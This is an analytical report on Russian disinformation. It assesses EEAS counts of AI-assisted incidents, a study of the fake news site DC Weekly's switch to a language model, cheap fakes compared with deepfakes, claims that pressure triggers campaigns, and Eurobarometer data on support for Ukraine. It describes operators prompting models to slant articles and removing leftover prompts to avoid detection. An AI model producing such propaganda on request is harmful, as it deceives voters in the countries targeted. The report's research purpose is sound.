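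Researchers distinguish disinformation from legitimate opinion by its content or by the conduct of those who spread it. The Pulaski Foundation's *New Wave of Russian Disinformation Against Poland in 2026* (2026) defines it as verifiably false or misleading material that someone creates or spreads for political, economic or social gain. The study does not try to establish the intent of individual users. The European Union's concept of foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) depends on conduct, such as hidden coordination. The Courchevel hotel story meets both definitions, but neither covers a German who openly argues that the money would be better spent on German schools, even if Russian strategists would welcome the argument.

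True and false stories are harder to separate when researchers classify narratives instead of individual claims. In *From Repetition to Recognition*, Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026) tested software for finding disinformation narratives. They define a narrative as a general assertion that a reader could agree or disagree with. "Ukraine is corrupt" is one such assertion, and both an accurate report about Energoatom and a forged hotel website support it. The researchers also note that lists of narratives reflect the backgrounds of the people who compile them.

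VoxUkraine's survey counts European experts who call support for Ukraine a "mistake" among the channels for disinformation, "whether intentional or not". But whether support is a mistake is a judgement that fact-checking can't settle. The survey also lists "Ukraine has lost the war" as a Russian narrative, while conceding that a return to Ukraine's 1991 borders is unrealistic in the near future. A stricter compiler could have classed that concession as an example of the same narrative.

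The classification can have serious consequences. PISM suggests that Poland consider seeking EU sanctions against activists, influencers and journalists who promote Russian information manipulation. But EU DisinfoLab acknowledges that it is impossible to know how many Poles who shared anti-Ukrainian content knew it was Russian disinformation. In Britain, the left-wing newspaper Morning Star complains that the Integrity Initiative, a government-funded counter-disinformation programme, targeted Jeremy Corbyn when he led the opposition. The review containing this complaint is hardly neutral, since it accuses NATO of whipping up hatred of Russia, but a state-funded body that monitors "disinformation" could plainly be used against domestic critics.

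## How much of Russian disinformation uses AI?

Nobody has directly measured the share of Russian disinformation that uses AI. The closest figure comes from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS, 2026), which found AI in 27 percent of the information manipulation incidents it recorded in 2025. That figure covers operators from any country and many uses of AI besides deepfakes.

### The European Union's count

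The EEAS recorded 540 incidents worldwide in 2025, containing about 43,000 pieces of content, or an average of 80 each. It attributed 29 percent of the incidents to Russia and 6 percent to China. The other 65 percent remain unattributed, though they showed signs of coordination with known Russian or Chinese channels.

EEAS analysts code each incident by the techniques its operators used. AI featured in 147 of the 540 incidents they recorded in 2025, or 27 percent. The number of incidents involving AI rose 259 percent from 41 in 2024, but this figure measures growth in the number of cases rather than in AI's share of them. If EEAS had also recorded 540 incidents in 2024, AI's share that year would have been about 8 percent.

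The EEAS's AI category includes translated articles, cartoons and logos for invented websites, as well as cloned voices and fake videos. Deepfakes, which McManus emphasises, therefore probably featured in fewer than 27 percent of incidents.

EEAS's discussion of AI gives no general test for whether an operator used it, but its case studies show what the evidence can look like. One Chinese network left its instructions to an image generator in the names of icon files, and published articles that still contained AI prompts and error messages. On another Chinese network, EEAS found poor, apparently automated translations but no clear evidence of a language model. An operator who reads an article before publishing it can delete leftover prompts, so the count probably misses a lot of AI-written text.

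These figures are also not enough to calculate the share of Russian incidents that used AI. The EEAS attributed about 157 incidents to Russia and found AI in 147 incidents of any origin, but does not state how many incidents belong to both groups. It does write that Russian and Chinese operators have fully embedded AI in their work, which suggests that they use it routinely.

Some accounts misreport these figures. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *russia and China Stepping up Hybrid Pressure on the EU's Information Space* (2026) describes all 540 incidents as involving AI, nearly four times the true number. Kohanets's *Russia Scales Up Disinformation Operations with AI, New Report Shows* correctly gives the AI share as 27 percent but puts Russia's share of attributed cases at 29 percent, when it was about 83 percent.

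### The 191 operations

Ukrinform's *Russia widely using AI in information warfare* reports a separate count by Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, which had recorded 191 Russian operations with AI-generated content on social media since the start of the year. The operations drew at least 84.5 million views and included face swaps, real videos with AI voices, videos under the names of reputable media, and fake pictures of soldiers and their families.

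Ukrinform's news archive, *War* (2025), shows that the story appeared on 22 April 2025, so the 191 operations took place in less than four months. Taran repeated the number in May 2026 as the total "since the start of 2025", when it was more than a year out of date.

The center counted 191 AI operations in those four months, more than the 147 AI incidents EEAS counted from all countries in the whole year. The two organisations must therefore have used different units or watched different channels, and probably both. Adding the two figures would mix operations with incidents and four months with twelve. It could also count some cases twice, since the two bodies work together, as they did on their joint study of Ukraine's bid to join the European Union. The center reported only operations that used AI, so its figure cannot show what share of Russian disinformation used AI, and dividing 191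 by 540 would be meaningless.

### What do the operators use AI for?

*Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (Hanhijärvi, 2026), a study for a Helsinki centre on hybrid threats, concludes that Russian operators have mostly used AI to do more of what they already did.

Video and voice get the most attention. During the 2026 Winter Olympics, Matryoshka released a video that began with a real press conference by Kirsty Coventry, president of the International Olympic Committee. According to Taran, a clone of her voice took over after a few seconds and insulted the Ukrainian athletes. In spring 2024, Hanhijärvi writes, a network of more than 40 accounts used text-to-speech software simply to narrate pro-Kremlin claims about Ukraine and the European elections. Many AI images are not deepfakes. Before the 2025 German election, fake accounts shared generated pictures of Germany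 in apocalyptic chaos, which were closer to political cartoons than to forged evidence.

**Written articles** are a less visible use of AI. Doppelganger, Matryoshka and Storm-1516 have all used language models to rewrite articles from real news sites. The output is sometimes small. EEAS estimates that a group of fake media brands run by the Social Design Agency published about 15 articles a week, some generated by AI and others written by people at a Moscow university. One or two writers could produce that many, so AI probably only saved the agency some wages.

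Translation may be the most valuable use of AI in Russian disinformation, although no count separates it from other uses. A firm in Moscow can now publish the same story in German, Polish and French on the same day without hiring people who know those languages well. EEAS found nearly identical texts in many languages, as one would expect if AI were translating them. A reader in Warsaw sees an ordinary Polish article, which deepfake detectors can't check because it is text.

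**Fake accounts** use AI-generated profile pictures, and Storm-1516 also generated pictures for the invented journalists on its websites. Ukraine Crisis Media Center, citing a joint statement by the FBI and other agencies, describes a bot farm with AI-managed accounts that served the state broadcaster RT.

**Planning** is the use of AI with the weakest evidence. In Odessa Journal's *How AI is shaping modern warfare and information battles*, Andrii Kovalenko, who heads Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, describes algorithms that analyse millions of posts to find anxious or tired groups, which operators then target with fakes. The leaked Russian plans for monitoring opinion leaders show an interest in similar analysis, but EEAS found that operators use AI to maintain a steady stream of content, often without a clearly defined audience.

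### A fake newspaper before and after AI

The best evidence of how a language model changes a disinformation operation comes from DC Weekly, the fake American news site that helped to spread the story about Zelensky's yacht. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues downloaded almost everything on the site before its exposure and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023 for their paper *Generative propaganda* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2025).

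Until 20 September 2023, the site copied articles from other outlets, mainly the right-wing American site The Gateway Pundit and RT, and replaced their names with its own. After that date the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched stories published elsewhere on the same day, now mostly by Fox News and Russian state media. One article included a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Others contained model-generated notes about the instructions used, such as being cynical about NATO or favouring Republicans.

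The site published 2.4 times as many articles per day after the change. Output had dropped in the two months before the change, so Wack and colleagues used the busier period before the drop as their baseline. Using the quiet months would have made the increase look larger. They can't rule out that the operators also hired staff or changed something else at the same time.

**Range of topics.** The researchers used software that sorts words into 28 topics and estimates what proportion of an article, *p*, belongs to each. They then calculated the article's entropy:

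*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*

An article about only one topic scores zero, and the score rises as an article spreads more evenly over several topics. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.45. Wack and colleagues interpret this as broader coverage, but the score measures the mix of topics within each article. A newspaper with one article on football, one on tax and one on Ukraine would score zero if each kept to its subject. Wack and colleagues also fitted the topics separately for each period, which makes the scores harder to compare. Their finding that the site began to use sources that covered more subjects is simpler and more convincing evidence. The site did so because the model could translate Russian articles and give mainstream ones a partisan slant.

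A second test found more content about guns and crime in October than in June. The war between Israel and Hamas began that October, but the increase remained after the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine.

To compare persuasiveness, the team randomly chose ten articles about the invasion of Ukraine from each period and showed them to American adults. The analysis included 880 participants, who rated how far they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the website. People who had read an article from either period agreed with its claim more than people who had not. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference in credibility.

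That is a respectable result for the model, because the older articles were copied from professional writers. But a study with 20 articles could miss a modest difference in how persuasive the two sets were. The study also doesn't show that the site influenced many Americans, because participants read the articles at the researchers' request and the study did not measure how many people visited DC Weekly.

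The operators also did not mainly use the model to invent lies about Ukraine. According to Wack and colleagues, most of the site's content was probably filler to make it look like a real newspaper. Among it, the operators placed more than a dozen carefully written false stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. The model also helped choose the filler by scoring articles for importance, and it gave a 75 to an article about abuses at the American tax service.

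McManus dates the doubling of disinformation to early 2023, several months before the site adopted AI. Other operators may have started using it sooner, but nothing published so far shows that AI caused the doubling.

### The case for cheap fakes

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case in a database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. For example, one candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. They estimated that making something similar to each of the 39 deceptive cases with actors, voice impersonators or photo editors would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. One video in the database actually used a hired actor and no AI.

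Fact-checkers counted seven times as many cheap fakes as AI-generated items in the 2024 American election, and more than 20 times as many in Bangladesh. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* says that AI did not drive two of the biggest falsehoods of the American campaign, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that distribution is the bottleneck for disinformation. AI makes a false video cheaper to produce but doesn't get people to watch it. The people most likely to accept the video already agree with its message, and a crude edit is enough for them. This fits Ward's account of McManus's report, in which many of the fakes are real images taken out of context.

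Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the database they reviewed may have missed many deepfakes, and another list, which started a few months earlier, had 133 entries. Most of the cases also had nothing to do with Russia, and domestic campaigners face legal and reputational risks that matter little to an anonymous contractor in Moscow. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), an interview study in Taiwan and India, found that influencers and political consultants often made their use of AI obvious to reduce those risks.

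The EEAS judged that much of the AI material in 2025 was low quality and attracted few real users, and that average viewers could easily recognise the AI videos of Storm-1516 and Matryoshka as fake. But it found that Storm-1516 was the only network in its study to reach authentic public debate, and that its content received between 5,000 and 4 million views. This reach is probably due more to the influencers who spread the network's stories than to AI. Storm-1516 also still makes videos without AI, such as staged footage of polling stations for the Moldovan election.

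### Have better and cheaper tools changed this?

Kapoor and Narayanan were writing about 2024, and the tools have improved much since then. CEDEM's *How Information Warfare Approaches Have Evolved*, by a Ukrainian non-governmental organisation, contrasts the clumsy Zelensky deepfake of 2022 with the convincing videos of 2025. C. Shawn Eib, who leads investigations at the detection firm Alethea, says in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that AI has lowered costs enough for many more firms to sell disinformation services. Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, a reprint of a WIRED article, attributes a "content explosion" in the Matryoshka campaign to free tools.

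Lower costs matter more for a thousand fakes than for one. The magician who made a fake Joe Biden phone message in 2024 needed 20 minutes and one dollar, according to PolitiFact. A human impersonator might have charged $300, which any political campaign could afford. But Matryoshka produced more than 700 videos in 2025, sometimes 20 in a day. At $300 each, they would have cost about $210,000 and required many actors and editors. A state could pay that but would be less willing to waste it on videos that nobody watches.

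Better tools therefore weaken the argument that AI adds nothing to disinformation, though more for production than for distribution. *Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'* (2025), an NBC News story, describes a study by the analytics company Graphika of nine influence operations. All nine, including Russian and Chinese ones, increasingly used AI for images, video, text and translation, often badly.

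Deepfakes will probably keep improving, and the faked captures of Ukrainian towns show that a good one can mislead people who follow the war closely. But no study has repeated Kapoor and Narayanan's comparison for Russian material from 2026, so the current ratio of deepfakes to cheap fakes is unknown.

### What Russian groups write about AI

*Russia, AI and the Future of Disinformation Warfare* (Wallner, 2025), a study for the think tank RUSI, examined how pro-Russian groups discuss AI among themselves. Wallner and two colleagues searched public channels for Russian and English keywords and analysed the posts before looking closely at channels linked to the Wagner mercenary group and at hackers such as NoName057(16).

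Many of the groups were enthusiastic about AI. One Telegram channel advertised for "neural network artists" who could use the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and "control generation rather than rely on luck". Hacker groups shared tutorials and lists of AI tools.

Users were much less happy with Russian products. They complained that the chatbots GigaChat and YandexGPT avoided saying that Crimea belongs to Russia, and one called YandexGPT "a terrible coward". GigaChat later began giving the official answer. Many users still preferred Western tools, which is consistent with Hanhijärvi's finding that Russian operators depend on products from the open market. Sanctions and a shortage of chips and specialists have held back Russia's own AI industry.

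Some of the harshest criticism of AI fakes came from the Wagner channels. They complained that poor AI-generated images and videos damage the credibility of better operations, and that people make them only so they can tell their superiors they have done something. ISW analyst Daniel Mealie describes a similar motive in combat units that fake their own advances. But Wagner's supporters had an interest in making their rivals look incompetent, so their complaints are not neutral evidence of the fakes' quality.

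Other posts mocked Western reports of German-language Russian campaigns by asking who in Russia spoke German well enough and suggesting Putin, though the obvious answer is machine translation. NoName057(16) treated Western research on AI and misinformation as proof of its success. Hanhijärvi reports from leaked documents that Russian operators also counted Western media attention as a measure of success. Alarmed coverage of a deepfake that few people watched can therefore help the operators justify their budget.

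Wallner concludes that AI is "reshaping, but not replacing" Russian disinformation. The posts in the study support this reasonably well, but they come from public channels where people also boast and recruit. The study doesn't show how common each opinion was or cover the senior intelligence officials who plan operations.

### Why the counts may mislead

A count of detected items depends on where analysts look. EEAS found 88 percent of its content on X, partly because X gives researchers easier access to data than most other large platforms. EEAS does not monitor every region or language, and it warns that its cases are a selective sample. Many AI-generated stories could circulate in a Polish Facebook group or a private WhatsApp chat without being counted.

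The count also depends on how well analysts recognise AI. Suppose operators used AI in 150 incidents in both 2024 and 2025, but analysts spotted it in 41 the first year and 147 the second, because they had better software and had started to look for it. The count would rise by 259 percent although the operators' use of AI had not changed. This is an extreme case. The tools did become cheaper and better, and Graphika independently found wider use, so at least part of the rise is probably real, but how much is much less certain. Better fakes are also harder to detect, so the count could fall while the use of AI grew.

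Some researchers try to avoid the problem by inferring AI use from patterns in large collections of posts, but these patterns can have other explanations. Cho and Yoon (2026), in *Amplification to Synthesis*, compared posts on X during presidential debates in 2016 and 2024. Within groups of posts on the same subject, average overlap in wording fell from 0.99 to 0.27, where 1 means identical vocabulary. They consider this consistent with the use of generative AI. But the 1,063 posts from 2016 came from known Russian trolls, while the 132,923 from 2024 were general posts about the election that nobody had attributed to a state. The overlap could therefore have fallen because the 2024 sample included ordinary people writing their own posts.

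Axios reports that the FBI, the State Department and the American cybersecurity agency CISA have cut the offices that exchanged information about foreign influence operations with private companies. If future counts include fewer American cases, reduced monitoring could be the reason. Researchers could re-examine the 2024 incidents with current software to separate the effect of better detection from that of wider AI use.

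## Does Russia spread more disinformation when it is under pressure?

Ward reports that Russian disinformation doubled in early 2023, but does not say what was counted or cite a source. The published figure closest to it in size and date is a count of cyberattacks.

### Where could the doubling come from?

That count appears in the CyberPeace Institute's *Cyber Dimensions of the Armed Conflict in Ukraine* (2023), a quarterly report from a non-governmental organisation in Geneva. The institute recorded 475 cyber incidents in countries other than Ukraine and Russia between January and March 2023, 98.7 percent more than in the previous quarter. McManus used the institute's data for *Catching Sandworm*, the companion study of Russian hacking, and could easily have used them again for the disinformation figure, but nothing published so far confirms this.

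About 95 percent of the 475 incidents were distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which hackers send a website so many requests that it stops responding. Such an attack may take a parliament's website offline for an afternoon, but it doesn't spread disinformation. The count also includes countries outside NATO, such as Japan.

The CyberPeace Institute does have a small category for disinformation and propaganda. In an appeal for funds, it put 128 of the 3,225 incidents from 2022 and 2023 in that category, or about five a month, including operations by both sides. In early 2023 it charted a rise in such incidents inside Russia, where hackers broke into radio and television stations to broadcast false air-raid warnings. McManus's figure isn't about disinformation if it comes from the institute's main count, and is based on only a few cases if it comes from the smaller category.

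Media Center Ukraine's *In 2023, the amount of propaganda in European news media almost doubled* (2023) reports that VoxCheck, VoxUkraine's fact-checking team, found 8,296 publications with Russian propaganda messages between February and October in Germany, Italy, Poland, Czechia, Slovakia and Hungary. All six countries are NATO members, so these publications fit Ward's description better than the cyberattacks do. But the count covers most of a year, and the article omits the 2022 total, so readers can't check the claim that propaganda almost doubled. VoxCheck analyst Myroslava Markova also said that even fairly good newspapers carried these messages when they quoted politicians from their own countries. Part of any increase may therefore have come from election campaigns in Poland and Slovakia.

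Other researchers found smaller changes, though they measured different things. Reset, a nonprofit group, tracked more than 2,200 pro-Kremlin accounts in ten languages for a study published as the European Commission's *Digital Services Act* (2023). It estimated that the accounts drew at least 16 billion views in the first year of the war, and its preliminary analysis found further growth in the first half of 2023. SiliconANGLE's *How Kremlin-backed social media campaigns continue to spread disinformation* (2023) puts the increase in average engagement at 22 percent. Engagement means likes, comments and shares, so it can rise even if Russia does not post more. Reset attributed most of the growth to Twitter (now X), which had dismantled its safety standards.

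In November 2022 X began to sell verified status, and in April 2023 Elon Musk announced that its algorithm would favour verified accounts. In *Verified Propagandists and the Hamas-Israel War* (2023), Rolf Fredheim of the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga identified 117 pro-Kremlin accounts that each paid eight dollars for verification. Their average views rose 109 percent afterwards. Verification may not explain the whole increase, because the accounts may have been growing anyway and Fredheim reports no comparison with similar accounts that didn't pay.

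Fredheim also tracked posts about NATO in Poland and the Baltic states, and found about as many from May to October 2023 as in the previous six months. This suggests that there was no large rise in posts on this subject in the summer. It doesn't rule out a doubling in January, which falls in the earlier period.

### What did *Catching Sandworm* test?

McManus studied whether identifiable events make Russian cyberattacks more likely. The two hypotheses were that Russia escalates after NATO states give Ukraine political or military support, and that it escalates after hostile diplomatic acts, such as public criticism or statements about sanctions. McManus used the CyberPeace data to build a timeline of attacks on Ukraine, NATO members and Britain, and compared it with British announcements, diplomatic interventions and speeches at international organisations. McManus also examined which sectors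 the hackers chose.

Ward, in *Russia’s hackers have the UK in their sights*, gives the British results:

- Recorded attacks rose from seven in all of 2022 to 27 in January 2023 alone.
- Attacks rose ninefold in a month after Britain announced that it would supply Ukraine with Storm Shadow missiles.
- They rose almost fivefold after a government spokesman called Russia a rival.

All of these are cyberattacks, so they could support McManus's explanation of disinformation only if the people who make forged videos respond to the same events as the people who attack websites.

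Even as evidence about hacking, the figures are difficult to interpret. With a base of only seven attacks in 2022, a single group that spends a few days attacking British websites can produce an enormous percentage increase. The CyberPeace Institute's largest increase for the summer of 2023 was 1,800 percent, for Moldova, and a rise from one incident to 19 would be enough to produce that figure. Ward doesn't give the monthly numbers behind the ninefold rise, so it could mean one attack followed by nine. According to McManus's event page for the study, attacks rose by more than 1,500 percent in a single year, and the rise was "directly linked" to British support. If the base is the seven attacks of 2022, that means more than 112 the following year.

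Monthly totals also can't show whether attacks came before or after an event. Britain announced on 14 January 2023 that it would send Ukraine 14 Challenger tanks. Some of the 27 attacks that month may have happened before the announcement, and those can't have been a response to it.

The January figure is hard to reconcile with the CyberPeace Institute's report for the quarter. The three most-attacked countries were Poland (73 incidents), the United States (47) and Germany (44), so Britain had at most 44. If 27 of those came in January, at most 17 came in February and March combined. Yet the institute describes attacks on Britain as climbing steadily through March and peaking at the end of the month, and mentions no British surge in January. The institute may have revised its data later, or McManus may have counted individual targets while the institute counted campaigns.

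### Do hackers retaliate?

Some cyberattacks are clearly responses to Western decisions about Ukraine. In July 2023 the Italian senate voted to recognise the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine, as a genocide. The hacker group NoName057(16) cited the vote as its reason before attacking Italian websites, according to the CyberPeace Institute's report for that summer, so we don't have to infer the motive from the timing. The German case is also fairly good evidence. Attacks on German organisations rose sharply after Germany promised Ukraine Leopard 2 tanks, and the tanks' manufacturer was a particular target.

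The institute also recorded cases that fit McManus's hypotheses badly. After the Netherlands and Denmark both agreed in August 2023 to give Ukraine F-16 fighter jets, attacks increased on Dutch organisations but not on Danish ones. In the first quarter of that year, the institute found no incidents related to Joe Biden's visit to Kyiv or to the International Criminal Court's arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin. It judged that the attacks that quarter on the Netherlands, Canada, Denmark and Portugal were probably unrelated to those countries' promises of tanks. It also saw attacks increase in some countries without a notable event beforehand.

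In other cases the institute calls a connection "highly likely", which means a probability of roughly 80 to 90 percent on the British intelligence scale it uses. These are analysts' judgements, based mostly on timing. The institute doesn't report how often attacks rose in weeks without an announcement, so it is hard to know how strongly the matches support a connection.

The pattern looks more like a lasting increase than a series of responses. The CyberPeace Institute had already recorded 239 attacks outside Ukraine and Russia in the last quarter of 2022, more than half of that year's total. It thought the likely cause was closer cooperation between pro-Russian hacker groups. The count was above 400 in each of the first three quarters of 2023.

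It is also a weak analogy for disinformation. A hacker group can choose a target and attack it within hours, while the Social Design Agency and Storm-1516 have to prepare a story and satisfy officials. They can react within days, but evidence that volunteers with DDoS software do so doesn't show that these two organisations do.

### How often would a spike match an event by chance?

Many events in early 2023 could have been triggers. Between January and March, at least 13 countries promised Ukraine tanks, Poland and Slovakia promised fighter jets, and the United States, Britain, the European Union and Japan announced sanctions.

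Suppose that four relevant announcements fall on random days in a 30-day month, and that an analyst counts a spike as a match if it comes within seven days of one. The chance that any one announcement falls in the seven days before the spike is 7/30, so the chance that it doesn't is 23/30. If the announcements are independent of one another, the chance that at least one precedes the spike is:

1 − (23/30)⁴ ≈ 0.65

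With four announcements, a spike unrelated to any of them would still appear to follow one about 65 percent of the time, and three such spikes in a row would all find a match 28 percent of the time. With eight announcements, the figure for a single spike is 88 percent. Real announcements often come in clusters, which lowers the chance, to 23 percent if all four fall on the same day. But analysts can raise it by allowing two weeks instead of one, or by adding speeches to the list after seeing the spike. British officials criticise Russia so often that analysts could find a spokesman's remark for almost any week.

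The same problem affects the most relevant study of disinformation itself, *Strategic Alternative Reality* (Hirsch, 2025), a master's thesis at Central European University. Hirsch analysed 156 Russian disinformation articles from EUvsDisinfo, a database run by the European Union's diplomatic service. The articles dated from 20 January to 9 May 2025, when the Trump administration was trying to negotiate a ceasefire. Hirsch found that articles reacting to particular developments far outnumbered the rest, and that such articles rose sharply after European declarations of support for Ukraine and after progress in the talks between Washington and Kyiv.

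This directly supports part of McManus's claim, and unlike *Catching Sandworm*, it concerns false stories. But Hirsch's timeline has 23 events in 110 days, so an article published on a random day in that period would have about an 85 percent chance of appearing on the day of an event or in the week after one. Honest reporting about Ukraine presumably also increased after the same summits. EUvsDisinfo's editors also choose which articles to record, and they may look harder when Ukraine is in the news.

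The European Union appeared in 104 of the articles and the ceasefire talks in 91, but sanctions appeared in only six. These counts fit a campaign about the negotiations and Europe's part in them better than one provoked by sanctions, at least in those months.

In a better test, researchers would choose the events in advance, such as every EU sanctions package and every promise of arms above a certain value, and compare the weeks after them with ordinary weeks. They could then move the events to random dates thousands of times and count how often the random dates matched the surges in disinformation as well as the real dates did. If that happened often, the original match would be weak evidence that pressure leads Russia to spread more disinformation.

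Testing this would require monitoring that stayed the same throughout. EuRepoC's *Cyber Conflict Briefing* (2023), from another database of cyber incidents, attributes part of a "striking increase" since February 2023 to its decision to start recording all attacks on critical infrastructure that March. CERT-EU's *Russia's war on Ukraine*, from the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, warns that analysts can only count what victims and partners report, and that DDoS attacks are easier to see than most. Recorded incidents can also fall for reasons unrelated to Russia. For example, the CyberPeace Institute has said that it lacks the money to keep its platform up to date.

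Results would also need margins of error. If a country sees an average of four new false stories a week and they appear independently, it will see eight or more in about one week in 20, so activity would double for a week two or three times a year by chance alone. In practice, operators release several stories together, which would make false alarms even more common.

### Elections, schedules and new tools

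Pressure on Russia also has several rivals as an explanation for the surges that are real.

Elections are the best documented of the other possible triggers. Kohanets reports that EU diplomats tied nearly half of the 540 incidents they recorded in 2025 to elections, protests or international crises. Germany, Poland, Romania, Moldova and Czechia were among the countries with election-related disinformation campaigns. An international crisis could well include a dispute over aid to Ukraine, so the figure doesn't rule out McManus's explanation. But an election's date usually has nothing to do with how the Russian army is doing, so a campaign that begins weeks before a vote and stops soon after is more likely to be about the vote.

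Some operations also follow a schedule. The planners of the campaign against Norway worked towards a conference with a fixed date, and the Social Design Agency's German project had a monthly target for articles. A contractor with a monthly quota has a reason to keep producing articles however the war is going. The Atlantic Council's *Undermining Ukraine* (2024), a study of Russian information operations in 2023, describes a "long game" to outlast the unity of Ukraine's allies, which implies steady effort more than a reaction to each setback.

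Changes in platforms can cause a surge in disinformation or only the appearance of one. Breaking Defense's *Brute force* (2024) reports that Moscow put more emphasis on TikTok, X and generative AI after many Western countries blocked its broadcasters RT and Sputnik. Researchers who monitor social media would have recorded this as growth even if Russia had only moved the same stories from television to TikTok. The ban was a form of Western pressure, so McManus could fairly count the move as a response to it, but a one-time response couldn't explain why activity rises after each new sanctions package.

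Cheaper tools should produce a lasting increase across many subjects, like the one at DC Weekly after it adopted a language model.

These explanations predict different patterns. Retaliation should be strongest in the country that made the decision and should fade over time. A change at X should affect posts in every language on X at about the same time, but not posts on Telegram. The doubling seems to describe monthly totals for all of NATO, which would hide these differences.

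### What happens when Russia is advancing?

If pressure causes Russia to spread disinformation, it should spread less when it has the advantage. The evidence is limited, but several of the clearest surges came when Russia was attacking or had just benefited from good luck.

Hybrid CoE (2022), a Helsinki centre that studies hybrid threats, described an "information offensive" that accompanied Russia's troop build-up around Ukraine in the second half of 2021. Russia was choosing the time and place of an invasion, and the disinformation prepared for it. Russian leaders complained about NATO's expansion in those months and may have felt threatened, but if feeling threatened counts as pressure, then Russia is always under pressure and the claim can't be tested. Cyberattacks followed a similar pattern. EU cybersecurity analysts called the first weeks of the invasion, when Russian columns were moving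 on Kyiv, the "fast and furious" phase.

Early 2023 is an awkward example for McManus. Ukraine's major advances around Kharkiv and Kherson had come the previous autumn, and by January Russian forces were attacking again and slowly capturing the ruins of Soledar and Bakhmut. Western governments were increasing their aid, which is one of the kinds of pressure that Ward lists, but Russia wasn't retreating.

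A sharper rise came that October, after Hamas attacked Israel. The verified pro-Kremlin accounts that Fredheim tracked went from an average of 3,500 posts a day in September to more than 6,000. They immediately linked the attack to Ukraine, falsely claiming that Hamas was using Western weapons meant for Kyiv. Fredheim thinks the accounts used the war in Gaza as an opportunity to draw attention away from Russia's conduct in Ukraine.

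A small piece of evidence does fit McManus's explanation. The CyberPeace Institute's running totals imply roughly 360 cyberattacks outside Ukraine and Russia in the last quarter of 2023, down from 472 in the third. By then Ukraine's counteroffensive had failed and Russia was attacking around Avdiivka. But these figures cover cyberattacks, not disinformation, and a drop in a single quarter could easily be a coincidence.

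More recent activity also seems to follow opportunities. The clips of Ukrainian soldiers surrendering near Pokrovsk spread in November 2025, while Russian troops were fighting their way into the city. ADASTRA found that Russian messaging in 2025 presented Russia as a peacemaker to American conservatives, an audience that Trump's return to office had made much more valuable.

Recorded Future's *Preparing for Russia’s New Generation Warfare in Europe* (2026) applies this reasoning to the future. The threat-intelligence company calls Russia's campaign of sabotage, hacking and propaganda against NATO since 2022 "largely opportunistic". It expects Putin to escalate over the next two years because tension between the United States and its allies gives him an opportunity that may end with the 2028 American election. It also thinks Europe's rearmament makes Putin keener to target Europe, so it allows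 that Russia may partly be reacting to pressure. These judgements rest partly on inferences about Putin's thinking, but they lead to a different forecast from McManus's. If American support for Ukraine falls and the fakes aimed at Europe increase anyway, opportunity will explain the increase better than pressure does.

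## Does the disinformation weaken Western support for Ukraine?

Europeans are less willing to pay for Ukraine's weapons than they were in 2022, but nobody has shown how much of that change, if any, comes from Russian disinformation. Military aid has also not closely followed public opinion. German military aid grew while German public support for it fell, and American military aid almost stopped in 2025 even though Americans had become more willing to help.

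To reduce aid by changing public opinion, a fake has to succeed at five steps:

| Step | Evidence that it happens |
|---|---|
| Voters in a donor country see the fake | Good for some campaigns, but view counts are unreliable |
| They believe it | Good in experiments, scarce outside them |
| They become less willing to help Ukraine | Weak |
| Politicians feel pressure from them | Weak, and hard to separate from ordinary opposition |
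| The government gives less | Very weak |

A fake can also skip the voters and persuade a politician directly.

### How has support changed since 2022?

The longest comparable record is Eurobarometer, the European Commission's survey of all 27 EU countries. Interviewers tell people that the EU has taken a series of actions in response to Russia's invasion, then ask how far they "agree or disagree with each of these actions taken" (European Commission, 2026). One action is financing the purchase and supply of military equipment to Ukraine.

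Agreement with that action has fallen slowly. The figures below come from EU Neighbours East, Euromaidan Press (2023), Ukrainska Pravda's *Survey says 59% of EU citizens support purchasing and supplying weapons* (2025) and two Commission press releases, *Europeans see strong benefits from EU membership* and *Eurobarometer shows great majority of Europeans see benefits from EU membership*.

| Survey | Agree with EU-financed arms |
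|---|---|
| June–July 2022 | 68% |
| Published February 2023 | 65% |
| Spring 2025 | 59% |
| Autumn 2025 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | 56% |

Interviewers spoke to 26,415 people for the latest survey. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 0.6 points, so the 12-point fall since 2022 is real, but the latest one-point drop may be sampling error.

Opinion on financial aid is harder to follow because the survey question changed. In one 2022 survey, 93 percent approved of humanitarian support and 80 percent of financial support, according to EEAS's *Eurobarometer*. A later survey also asked about them separately and found 86 and 65 percent, according to Kyiv Independent's *Poll*. The spring 2026 survey combined the two, and 75 percent agreed with "financial and humanitarian support". That is much higher than the figure for weapons, but some respondents may have been thinking of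 medicine and blankets rather than loans to the Ukrainian government.

The EU average also hides large differences between countries. Ukrainska Pravda compared nine Eurobarometer surveys in the ten EU countries that help Ukraine most, plus Hungary and Slovakia. InoSMI, a Russian state site that translates foreign articles, republished the analysis as *ЕС устал помогать. Опросы показали, где поддержка Украины упала больше всех* (2026). The headline is a statement that the EU is tired of helping, while the title in the web page's code is still a question about whether Europe is tired. The numbers seem sound, since the EU-wide ones match the Commission's.

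| Country | 2022 | Spring 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 91% | 88% | −3 |
| Netherlands | 85% | 78% | −7 |
| France | 62% | 52% | −10 |
| Germany | 70% | 59% | −11 |
| Spain | 67% | 55% | −12 |
| Slovakia | 50% | 35% | −15 |
| Belgium | 73% | 56% | −17 |
| Poland | 91% | 70% | −21 |
| Hungary | 57% | 34% | −23 |

Sweden had the highest support in 2026, at 93 percent. Italians were almost evenly split, with 49 percent for and 48 percent against.

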